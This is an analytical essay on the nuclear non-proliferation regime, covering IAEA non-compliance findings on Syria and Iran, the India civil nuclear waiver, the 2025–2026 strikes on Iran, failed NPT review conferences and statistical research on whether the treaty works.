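The Agency took almost four years to reach a judgement. Hibbs (2011) reports that its Director General, Yukiya Amano, first studied American intelligence and then looked for public evidence that might confirm it. That evidence included French satellite radar data, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2011). Amano had good reason to check after the false claims about Iraq. In May 2011 he told the Board that the building was very likely a reactor. On 9 June the Board found Syria in non-compliance for failing to declare the reactor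 or supply its design, and reported the country to the Security Council.

Seventeen members voted for the finding. Six voted against it, including Russia, China and Pakistan, and eleven abstained, including India, according to Space Daily's *IAEA reports Syria to UN over nuke allegations*. Russia and China argued that there was no need to involve the Council because the site no longer existed. Both could veto any Council action, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN* noted. The Council discussed the matter in July and took no action.

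Syria answered the IAEA's questions only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In August 2026 the new authorities showed inspectors the buried remains of the reactor and several related sites. Workers dug up 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods, at one related site that Syria had never declared, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria's past secret nuclear activities* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026) reports that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said the reactor had been almost complete and could have produced material for weapons. On 9 September the Board ended its finding without objection. Reuters' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* reports that the uranium will stay in Syria under IAEA oversight.

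The case for an air strike is stronger in Syria than at Osirak in 1981. No foreign technicians or inspectors would have monitored the Syrian reactor, and no evidence has emerged that Syria built another. But the raid destroyed evidence and gave Russia and China their argument against further action.

### When the Board finds a breach

Since 1991 the Board has made seven formal findings of non-compliance, two of them against Iran.

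| State | Date of finding | Breach | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | July 1991 | Secret enrichment programme | The Council condemned Iraq; inspectors dismantled the programme under the ceasefire terms |
| Romania | June 1992 | Separation of about 0.1 g of plutonium in 1985, under Ceaușescu | The Board told the Council for information only; no penalty |
| North Korea | April 1993 | Refusal to let inspectors check its plutonium declaration | Talks and a freeze, then withdrawal; UN sanctions from 2006 |
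| Libya | March 2004 | Secret enrichment programme and undeclared uranium | The Board told the Council for information only and praised Libya's cooperation |
| Iran | September 2005 | Undeclared enrichment and other work | Report to the Council in February 2006; UN sanctions from that December |
| Syria | June 2011 | Undeclared reactor | No Council action; finding ended in September 2026 |
| Iran | June 2025 | Failure to explain undeclared material and sites | Israel attacked Iran the next day; the Board reported the case to the Council in September 2026 |

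Libya and Syria both avoided penalties despite the gravity of their breaches, but for different reasons. Libya had bought a weapon design but had already agreed to disarm. Two permanent members of the Security Council opposed action against Syria, which had nearly finished a reactor.

The table omits two cases in which the Board made no finding. In August 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had used lasers in 2000 to enrich about 0.2 g of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent. They had also separated about 0.7 g of plutonium in the early 1980s. In early 2005 the IAEA reported that Egypt had not declared some uranium compounds and experiments in which its scientists had irradiated small amounts of uranium and thorium.

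Pierre Goldschmidt, then the IAEA's deputy head for safeguards, has since argued that both cases were plainly non-compliance and that the Board decided them on political grounds. Under the Agency's statute, the Board "shall" report non-compliance to the Security Council, so in his view it cannot choose which cases to report. Leniency towards some states also lets others, Iran in particular, complain of double standards.

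The Board expressed serious concern about South Korea but noted that the quantities were small, the government had cooperated and there was no sign of the experiments continuing. The Board has some discretion, since neither the statute nor the safeguards agreements define how serious a failure must be to count as non-compliance. Governments might also be less willing to report old mistakes if every admission led to a referral to the Security Council.

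Goldschmidt has the stronger argument, because the Board's reasons do not distinguish South Korea and Egypt from earlier cases. Romania had separated less plutonium than South Korea, and its new government had brought the matter to the Agency itself. Libya had cooperated fully. In both cases the Board made a finding and reported it to the Council for information only, which did the state no harm. The Board could have done the same for South Korea and Egypt, and the next government to receive a finding would have had less reason to complain.

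### The exception for India

On 18 July 2005 President Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced that the United States would seek full civil nuclear cooperation with India. American law and the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules barred such cooperation because India would not open all its nuclear plants to inspection. Bush pursued the deal because he wanted India as a partner against China's growing power.

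In return, India promised to separate its civil plants from its military ones and to put the civil plants under permanent IAEA safeguards. It also promised to adopt an Additional Protocol, tighten its export controls, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, and not sell enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries that did not have it. Under the separation plan of March 2006, India opened to inspection 14 of the 22 power reactors it was running or building. It kept the other eight closed, along with its fast breeder reactors and its weapons plants, and it would decide for itself whether each future reactor was civil or military.

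Congress changed the law that December. The suppliers' group decides by consensus, so any member could have blocked the plan. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out for tougher conditions, such as an automatic end to trade if India tested another bomb. They gave way on 6 September 2008, after heavy American pressure and after India's foreign minister publicly repeated the promise not to test. The waiver does not automatically end trade if India tests, although American law would end American cooperation.

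Supporters of the deal argued that thirty years of refusing nuclear sales to India had not disarmed it and would not now. They added that India had never run anything like Khan's network, and that having most of its power reactors under inspection was better than having a handful. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, agreed. India also accepted export rules it had previously denounced as the rules of a cartel.

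Critics replied that India had given up very little. It already had a moratorium on nuclear tests, it made no promise to stop producing material for bombs, and inspecting its civil reactors would not slow the work at its military ones. The parties to the treaty, by contrast, had accepted inspection of everything. In 1995, as part of the package that made the treaty permanent, they had agreed that new nuclear supplies should go only to countries that accepted the same inspections. South Africa had dismantled six bombs to qualify for nuclear trade, which India could now have while keeping its weapons.

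The critics' most specific charge was that importing uranium for civil reactors would let India use more of its own to make plutonium for weapons. India mines little uranium, and around 2008 its power reactors were running at roughly half their capacity for lack of fuel. In 2005 the Indian strategist K. Subrahmanyam, who supported the deal, had openly described freeing domestic uranium for weapons as an advantage.

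There is little sign so far that the waiver made much difference to the size of India's arsenal. SIPRI estimated that India had 60 to 70 warheads in 2008 and about 190 in 2026, but Pakistan's arsenal grew from about 60 to 170 without a waiver. India's weapons plutonium has come mainly from research reactors, which use far less uranium than power stations. The uranium imports removed a possible limit on India's arsenal, but nobody outside the Indian government knows whether India would otherwise have reached that limit.

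### Pakistan's demand and China's answer

Pakistan asked for the same terms, but Bush refused in Islamabad in March 2006, saying that Pakistan and India had different needs and histories. Khan had confessed only two years earlier. Pakistan has since blocked negotiations in Geneva on a treaty to end the production of material for bombs, arguing that the waiver lets India build a larger stock.

China supplied Pakistan with the reactors that the United States would not. When China joined the suppliers' group in 2004, it said that an existing contract for a second power reactor at Chashma would go ahead. It later sold Pakistan two more reactors there and two much larger ones near Karachi, and in 2024 work began on a fifth at Chashma. China maintains that earlier agreements cover these sales, but the United States disputed this. The reactors are under IAEA safeguards and Pakistan's military plants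 are not, so Pakistan has received much the same terms as India without a formal exemption.

India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group itself in May 2016, and Pakistan applied a week later. At the group's meeting in Seoul that June, China insisted that the group either admit only NPT members or first agree on a rule for all non-parties. India is still not a member. It has since joined the three other main export-control groups, which cover missiles, conventional arms, and chemical and biological materials, and China belongs to none of them.

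The trade has been smaller than its promoters expected. India has imported uranium from Russia, Kazakhstan, Canada and others, and Russia is building more reactors at Kudankulam, in the south. By the start of 2026, no American or French company had begun building a reactor there or elsewhere in India. The main obstacle was a 2010 Indian law that exposed suppliers to claims after an accident, and parliament replaced it only in December 2025.

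No party has left the NPT to seek India's terms. Few could expect to get them, since India owed its exemption to its size and to American worries about China. The waiver did more damage to the suppliers' rule than to the treaty, because China could cite it whenever another government objected to the reactors in Pakistan.

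## 2002 to 2026: Iran, the attacks on its nuclear sites and the deadlocked reviews

While India was gaining access to foreign reactors without joining the treaty, Iran, a party since 1970, came under UN sanctions for an enrichment programme it had partly hidden from inspectors. A 2015 agreement limited the programme, but the United States left it in 2018, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. By December 2026 the IAEA had access to only one power station in Iran and did not know where the country's highly enriched uranium was.

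### Natanz and the first finding

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile announced that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. IAEA officials who visited Natanz in February 2003 saw underground halls with room for about 50,000 centrifuges. Building the plant had not in itself broken Iran's safeguards agreement, because Iran still followed the old rule, which let a state declare a plant when it was nearly finished. Iran did not accept the stricter 1992 rule until February 2003.

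Inspectors established during 2003 that Iran had breached its obligations in earlier work. It had imported uranium from China in 1991 without reporting it, used some of it to test centrifuges, experimented with laser enrichment and separated a little plutonium. In October Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment, and in December it signed an Additional Protocol. The Board made no finding of non-compliance while these talks went on. In August 2005 Iran resumed turning uranium into the gas that centrifuges use, and in September the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. When the Board reported the case to the Security Council in February 2006, Iran stopped applying the protocol, which it had never ratified.

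Iranian officials maintained that the programme was for power-station fuel and that Article IV of the NPT protected it. In July 2006 the UN Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, and between December 2006 and 2010 it adopted four rounds of sanctions, with Russia and China voting for each. The NPT sets no limit on enrichment, but UN members must obey the Council's binding decisions even when these prohibit something another treaty allows.

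Iran then gave the Council more reason for suspicion. In 2007 it announced that it was going back to the old reporting rule, though the IAEA said Iran could not do this on its own. In 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed a second Iranian enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort to develop a weapon until the end of 2003, and that some of the work had continued until 2009. The agency had no credible sign of such work after 2009.

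Sabotage slowed the programme less than the attackers probably hoped. Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, infected the industrial controllers at the Natanz plant. It made the centrifuges spin too fast and then too slowly, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the start of 2010, most likely because of the worm, but the plant's output kept growing. Journalists have traced Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither government has admitted responsibility.

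### The deal of 2015

Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) on 14 July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. It accepted limits that the NPT does not impose, in return for sanctions relief. The limits were meant to lengthen its breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough material for one weapon.

| | Before the deal | Limit under the deal | June 2025 |
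|---|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment | Nearly 20% | 3.67% for 15 years | 60% |
| Enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg of uranium gas (203 kg of uranium) for 15 years | 9,875 kg of uranium |
| Centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104 for 10 years, of which 5,060 could enrich | Around 20,000, many of faster types |
| Breakout time | 2 to 3 months | At least a year, for 10 years | Probably under a week |

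A rough calculation shows where the year came from. Making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from natural uranium takes a little over 5,000 separative work units, the measure of enrichment effort. Iran's basic centrifuge supplies about 0.9 units a year, so 5,060 machines supply about 4,500 and would need about fourteen months. Starting with the permitted stock of low-enriched uranium would cut this to about a year.

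The enrichment limit mattered so much because most of the effort in enriching uranium comes early. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. Uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent contains 26, at 20 per cent it contains four, and at 60 per cent it contains less than one. A country that holds uranium at 60 per cent has therefore already removed almost all the uranium-238 it must remove to reach 90 per cent, the usual level for weapons.

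Iran also filled the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak with concrete, applied the Additional Protocol again, and let inspectors follow its uranium from the mines and its centrifuges from the workshops. The IAEA (2025) estimated the cost of this extra verification at 10.4 million euros a year.

The negotiators designed the enforcement process so that a veto could not block the return of sanctions. If a participant told the Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments, the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. If the complaining state was a permanent member, it could veto that resolution. This "snapback" meant that Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran as they had protected Syria.

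President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to it. He objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. The United States reimposed sanctions, which deterred European companies too from doing business with Iran. Iran stayed within the limits for another year and then began to exceed them one by one. In January 2021 it began enriching uranium to 20 per cent, and in February it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and shut inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops. That April, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, it began enriching to 60 per cent.

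Iran expanded its nuclear program after the United States left the deal, whose early limits would have run until at least the end of 2025. No evidence from the years when all the participants kept the deal suggests that Iran would have broken it. Critics of the deal can point out that the speed of the expansion shows how little of its capability Iran had given up.

### Ten weapons' worth

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025. This stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, which is 10.6 significant quantities at 25 kg each, or enough for about ten weapons. Iran also had 6,024 kg of uranium enriched to at most 5 per cent. This contained up to 301 kg of uranium-235, or four significant quantities at the 75 kg threshold for low-enriched uranium, but it would have needed far more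 enrichment before it could be used in weapons.

These figures measure only the amount of material. To make a weapon, Iran would still have had to turn the gas into metal and build a working device, which most estimates suggest would have taken several months to more than a year. American intelligence had judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon.

### From the finding to the war

The Board's second finding, on 12 June 2025, concerned traces of uranium at undeclared sites, which Iran had failed to explain since 2019. It did not concern the 60 per cent uranium, which Iran had declared and which the treaty allowed it to make. Nineteen members voted for the finding, three voted against and eleven abstained.

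Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day. On 22 June the United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and the attacks ended on 24 June. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency.

That August Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback, weeks before their right to do so expired. During the thirty days that followed, the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on 9 September on a procedure for inspectors to return. The sanctions came back on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *No Agreement on Way Forward, UN Political Chief Tells Security Council*, though Russia and China, two of Iran's most important partners, consider the step invalid. Their vetoes could not stop the sanctions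 from returning in law. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iran did nothing to carry out the Cairo agreement and cancelled it on 20 November, when the Board demanded an account of the uranium.

In February 2026 American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva, with Grossi there to advise on verification. On 28 February, two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Fighting continued until a ceasefire in April, and a Pakistani-mediated memorandum between President Trump and President Masoud Pezeshkian followed on 17 June. According to Arms Control Today's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, both sides declared an immediate and permanent end to military operations and pledged not to start new ones.

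The memorandum of understanding between the U.S. and Iran settled little about Iran's nuclear program (Axios, *Full text of U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding*, 2026). Iran repeated that it would not procure or develop nuclear weapons. The two governments would decide later what to do with the enriched uranium, with dilution in Iran under IAEA supervision as the minimum, and they left enrichment itself to further talks. In early July they fought again over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. Trump declared the ceasefire over but said that talks would continue (Holland and Alashray, *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*, 2026). Each government accuses the other of breaking the memorandum.

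In early December, the United States was blockading Iranian ports, and Trump said he no longer needed an agreement. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that Iran will not reopen the strait until the United States meets seven conditions, and that Trump thinks new Israeli strikes would "make sense".

### What inspectors can see

Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location to the IAEA. Since June 2025 inspectors have had no access to the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow or to the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran stored its most highly enriched uranium. The IAEA also does not know the exact location of one declared facility, a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran announced just before the first attack. Iran had agreed to a visit, but the bombing prevented it.

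The exception is the power station at Bushehr, which the attacks did not disable. Inspectors went there in early June 2026. On 28 July a deputy foreign minister said that no inspectors were in Iran and that the country had stopped making declarations. Inspectors returned to Bushehr in September and October and checked its nuclear material, according to the text of Grossi's November report in the Iranian outlet Tabnak. Murphy (2026) writes in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that these were the only inspections of the quarter.

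Grossi told the Security Council on 27 October that his staff had seen no sign of repairs at the bombed plants in satellite pictures, but that pictures were no substitute for access. Infobae's *El OIEA no detecta que Irán haya reconstruido sus instalaciones bombardeadas* (2026) notes the Agency's estimate in March that a little over 200 kg of the 60 per cent uranium was still at Isfahan, with more at Natanz. Two hundred kilograms would be enough for nearly five weapons. However, the Agency had not measured the stock, and in February it had seen vehicles going regularly to the tunnel entrances. Containers of the gas are small enough to move by lorry.

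The IAEA therefore cannot conclude that Iran has diverted no nuclear material, though that is not evidence that Iran has diverted any. The agency has also been unable to count Iran's centrifuges properly since February 2021, well before the bombing, so it could not rule out a small secret enrichment plant even if it found all the uranium it knew about.

### Whether Iran may refuse

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, told the Board in September 2026 that Iran had not suspended its obligations but could not perform them. He relied on two rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, one that excuses a state when performance has become impossible and another that applies when circumstances have fundamentally changed (Najafi 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). He pointed out that the Agency itself had withdrawn its inspectors because Iran was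 unsafe.

This argument is reasonable for a collapsed tunnel or a hall full of unexploded bombs, but Iran has withheld much more than that. The IAEA lists thirteen declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks did not touch, and Iran has kept inspectors out of most of them, including the research reactor in Tehran. The safeguards agreement also requires a written report on the damaged sites and their material, which Iran could send without letting anyone in. Both rules in the Vienna Convention exclude a state that brought about the change by its own breach. The two sides dispute whether Iran did, since the Board's finding came before the attacks but did not authorise them.

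The Board took more than a year to report the finding to the UN Security Council. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement for Britain, France, Germany and the United States, lists five meetings at which the Board held off reporting to give Iran time. The four governments argued in September 2026 that the IAEA's statute required the Board to report. Goldschmidt had made the same complaint about South Korea and Egypt twenty years earlier. When the Council met to discuss the matter in October, Russia and China voted against even adopting the agenda. They lost by 11 votes to 2, with two abstentions, because no state can veto a procedural decision.

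### Whether force upheld or damaged the treaty

Israel justified the attack of June 2025 as self-defence, saying that Iran was close to a bomb and that Israel could not wait, given Iranian leaders' long record of calling for its destruction. The American case was more general. Trump has said that both campaigns aimed to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, and that the first "obliterated" its programme. On this view, the treaty had failed to stop a party from collecting enough material for ten bombs, so somebody had to enforce its purpose from outside.

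The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, but they may not have been lawful. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, and the Council had not authorised the attacks. Grossi said during the first war that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon, which weakens the claim that an attack on Israel was imminent. He also reminded the Board that the IAEA's member states had passed resolutions declaring that an armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the Charter.

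Iran's complaint is partly about who bombed it. Israel, a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT, and the United States, one of the treaty's depositaries, attacked a party to the treaty at sites the IAEA was inspecting. Israel broke no duty under the NPT by doing so. Iran's membership gave it no protection, because the treaty does not prohibit attacks on its parties and the assurances of 1995 cover only nuclear weapons. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid on Osirak in 1981, but it did not condemn the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026.

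Iranian officials also say that the inspections helped the attackers. Israel struck the day after the Board's finding in 2025, and the war of 2026 began a day after the IAEA reported activity near the bombed sites (Mint, *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote*). Both campaigns must have taken far longer to prepare, so the timing does not show that Grossi's reports caused either attack. But the suspicion has practical effects. In November the State Department offered 20 million dollars for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Grossi had to assure Iran that his inspectors would protect what they learned (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear programme, says that the IAEA cannot ask for inspections while it refuses to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog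 cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

European governments have taken a position between the two. President Emmanuel Macron of France said in June 2025 that the aim of stopping Iran's programme was legitimate but that the American strikes had no legal basis. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said that Israel was doing the "dirty work" for all of them. France, Germany and Britain brought back the sanctions and pressed for the referral, and they have blamed Iran for the missing inspections.

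Before June 2025, inspectors were in Iran's plants almost every day. Iran could have made weapons-grade uranium within a week, but the inspectors would probably have noticed it trying. Now Iran would need longer, because it must first recover the uranium and build or repair a plant, but no inspectors are there to notice. If Iran never builds a bomb, supporters of the strikes will credit them, though, as with Osirak, proving this would require knowing what Iran would otherwise have done. The strikes have already damaged inspection. A government deciding how much to show the IAEA now has to consider that an attacker could use an accurate declaration to choose targets.

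### The debate about leaving

Iranian politicians have threatened for years to leave the NPT, and the threats became more formal in the autumn of 2026. On 20 September lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called on the country to review its defence doctrine and consider leaving the treaty. According to the Russian newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda, the foreign ministry confirmed that officials were discussing withdrawal and said that Iran was still a party.

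No withdrawal bill had passed by early December, perhaps because staying in the treaty while admitting almost no inspectors gives Iran most of the secrecy of leaving without the announcement. To leave, Iran would have to give three months' notice under Article X, with American and Israeli aircraft in range and a US president who has threatened to hit a fortified site near Natanz "very soon". It would also lose its best legal argument, that it is a party under attack, and embarrass Russia, which opposes withdrawal. Supporters of withdrawal can fairly question what membership still brings, since Iran already has the sanctions and bombing that a state might expect for leaving, while North Korea, which left, has nuclear weapons and is not attacked. However, North Korea could threaten Seoul with artillery while it built those weapons.

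### Three conferences without a result

The treaty's parties meet about every five years to review it, and by custom they adopt a final document only if nobody objects. In 2010 they agreed on 64 actions and planned a 2012 conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. That conference never took place, and the parties have not agreed on a final document since 2010.

In 2015 the draft final document would have had the UN Secretary-General call the Middle East conference by March 2016, whether or not all the states of the region had agreed on the agenda, so Israel could not have delayed it. The United States, Britain and Canada rejected the draft, and the parties ended up without a document because of the wishes of Israel, which was not a party to the treaty. In 2022 only Russia objected to the draft, because of passages about the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine,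 which Russian troops had seized.

The review conference of May 2026 failed over a sentence in paragraph 15 of the last draft, which read, "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." Every non-nuclear-weapon party has promised much the same in Article II, but the sentence named only Iran. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected the sentence and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its safeguarded sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and did not put the text forward.

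He had already cut it from thirteen pages to eight to try to reach agreement. The cuts included a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, apparently because Russia objected to it, and its removal dismayed Japan and South Korea. The American delegate said afterwards that Iran had held the others hostage, and that "we may have witnessed the end of the relevancy" of the reviews, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

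That view is probably too pessimistic. The conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005 also ended without a final document, and no party's obligations depend on one. All three recent failures came from wars or regional disputes that diplomats in New York could not have settled, and each time very few states opposed a text that most would have accepted. The failures still matter because the conferences are the only regular occasion on which states without nuclear weapons can get the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to make any commitments. The next conference is in 2031.

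### The quarrel over disarmament

Those states have a grievance about disarmament that is unrelated to Iran. The International Court of Justice advised unanimously in 1996 that Article VI requires states to negotiate on nuclear disarmament and to bring the negotiations to a conclusion. In 2000 the nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. In their defence, they point out that the number of warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to some 12,000 today. But nearly all of that reduction was American and Russian, and much of it resulted from the end of the Cold War.

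Since New START expired in February 2026, the two largest arsenals have been without agreed limits for the first time since 1972. Kimball (2026) writes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that no nuclear-armed states are negotiating limits or reductions, and argues that none of the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to comply with Article VI. The five blame one another. American officials point to China's growing arsenal and want talks among all five. China replies that the country with the largest arsenal, by which it means the United States, should go first. Russia has offered to keep to New START's limits for another year.

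They did cooperate in removing commitments from the 2026 draft. Early versions referred to the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START and a halt to producing material for bombs. They also included the principle that making the treaty permanent in 1995 did not entitle any state to keep nuclear weapons permanently. The last version contained none of this and called for "constructive dialogue" that might help future talks. Article VI sets no deadline, so slow progress is hard to call a breach, but the absence of negotiations is much harder to defend because negotiating is the one thing the article plainly requires.

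States frustrated with Article VI had already negotiated a second treaty. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted at the United Nations to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it, Singapore abstained, and the nuclear-armed states stayed away. The treaty took effect in January 2021 and has more than 70 parties. It bans parties from having, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and from letting another state station such weapons on their territory. A nuclear-armed state may join after disarming, or by accepting a plan to disarm by a deadline.

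Supporters such as Austria, Ireland and Mexico say that the ban carries out Article VI, and hope it will make nuclear weapons as disreputable as chemical ones. The United States, Britain and France said on the day of the vote that they did not intend ever to join, arguing that the ban ignores the reasons states rely on deterrence. Critics also warned that it might draw governments away from the NPT, but no party has left that treaty for the ban. Every state that has accepted the ban so far had already given up nuclear weapons or never had any.

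## What the evidence shows about joining, complying and staying out

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared in 1963. Political scientists disagree about how much the NPT contributed to this, beginning with the question of which states join. Sceptics suspect that the treaty, like the 2017 ban, mostly binds states that would not have built a bomb anyway.

### Why counting bombs is not enough

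*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. A treaty with no effect could have the same record if the states that joined were the ones that didn't want a bomb, which statisticians call a selection problem. Suppose that ninety of a hundred states have no interest in a bomb and ten do. The ninety join, the ten stay out, and five of the ten build one. Half of the non-parties and none of the parties then have the bomb, although the treaty changed nobody's plans.

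Real parties are more varied than that. Some governments join because they give up nothing by doing so. Others want a bomb but join under pressure from allies, or to get reactors, and then find that inspections hinder them. A third group inherits a membership it would not have chosen and cannot leave without revealing what it wants. Saddam Hussein was close to that position when Jafar persuaded him to keep Iraq in the treaty. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes these groups and notes that researchers cannot tell them apart in the data, because a government that wants a bomb has a strong reason to pose as one that doesn't.

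The data are also limited. Few states have ever built nuclear weapons, and historians still argue about when several programmes began and ended, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change a result. CSIS lists thirteen statistical studies, of which six found less proliferation among the treaty's parties and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship.

### Comparing similar states

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most careful attempt to deal with selection in their 2016 article *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* For each country in each year, they estimated from the country's circumstances how likely it was to have ratified the treaty by then. They then paired country-years that were similar on this and other measures, but where one country was a party and the other was not. According to CSIS, they estimated that a non-party had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear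 weapons in a given year, against 1.14 per cent for a party, a reduction of more than four fifths.

Matching can balance only the factors researchers can measure. A government that has secretly decided never to seek a bomb is more likely to join the treaty and less likely to start a programme, so the estimate of the treaty's effect wrongly includes the difference that decision makes. Fuhrmann and Lupu tested how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to reverse their finding, and found that it would have to be quite strong. CSIS considers theirs the best statistical evidence available but doubts that any method can settle the question, since nobody can assign states to the treaty at random. Almost every state had also joined by 2000, so the non-parties in the comparison must come mostly from earlier decades, and the estimate may not describe the treaty's effect today.

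Jeffrey Kaplow takes a different approach to the selection problem. Researchers can learn little about a government from its signature on the NPT, because nearly all governments have signed. But there are many other agreements on nuclear exports, inspections and tests, and states differ in how many they accept. Kaplow (2015) uses these differences to build a "nonproliferation score", an estimate of how far a government favours the restrictions in general. Researchers can use the score to separate reluctant parties from willing ones.

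Kaplow (2014) asked why compliance rises and falls while the treaty's text stays the same. He argues that states restrain themselves partly because they expect others to do so, and that they judge this by the treaty's record. Using data on violations, he found that the record does affect later compliance. Each undetected or unpunished breach would then be more harmful than it looks, because it also weakens the case for restraint elsewhere. However, it is hard to rule out that the same wars and rivalries caused both the earlier and the later violations. The record has also never been very bad, since even at the worst point six parties were seeking nuclear weapons.

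### Sanctions that nobody sees

The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 and 1990 without stopping its nuclear programme, and other well-known cases are similar. Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that these cases understate the effect of sanctions. A government that depends heavily on American trade, aid or protection, and believes the threat, never starts a programme, so there is nothing to punish. The governments that do start are those that can bear the penalty or don't expect one, so the sanctions that are actually imposed mostly fail.

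Nicholas Miller of Brown University used data from 1950 to 2000 to test whether the threat of American sanctions deters states from seeking nuclear weapons. Before the US sanctions laws of the late 1970s, a government could reasonably doubt that the United States would punish it for starting a weapons programme. Afterwards, the states most dependent on the United States became much less likely to start one, though sanctions still did not halt programmes already under way. Miller's simplest evidence is that nearly a dozen countries started work on a bomb between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

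The timing fits Miller's argument, but it also fits other explanations. By 1980 the treaty had more than a hundred parties, the main suppliers had agreed on common export conditions, and many of the countries with both the means and the motive to acquire nuclear weapons had already tried. The link with dependence on the United States is better evidence for Miller's argument, since a general change in international conditions should have affected dependent and independent states alike.

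Sanctions can occasionally stop a programme that has begun. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller finds that this happens when the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of punishment. Taiwan met both conditions in the 1970s. Pakistan's leaders were less dependent, and after 1979 they had good reason to expect the United States to waive sanctions.

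A threat also needs a believable promise to end the penalty if the other side complies. Miller (2019) recommended making sanctions relief prompt and worthwhile, and sometimes also lifting penalties imposed for other reasons. Reviewing Miller's later book for the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF, one scholar cites President Trump's exit from the Iran deal as a sign of how tempting it is for a president to drop a commitment made by a predecessor from the other party. A government that expects this has less to gain from complying.

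### A worked example of joining

Simple arithmetic shows why some states join the treaty and others stay out. Suppose a state gets 0 if it stays outside. If it joins, it loses 3 in security and influence by giving up the weapon and gains 1 because its neighbours then have less reason to arm, a net loss of 2. The state also benefits from other countries' restraint, but it gets that benefit whether or not it joins, so this does not affect the choice.

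| Situation | Calculation | Value of joining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty alone | −3 + 1 | −2 | Stay out |
| Benefit of 2.5 for members only | −3 + 1 + 2.5 | +0.5 | Join |
| Same benefit, but an armed rival outside adds a cost of 4 | −3 + 1 + 2.5 − 4 | −3.5 | Stay out |

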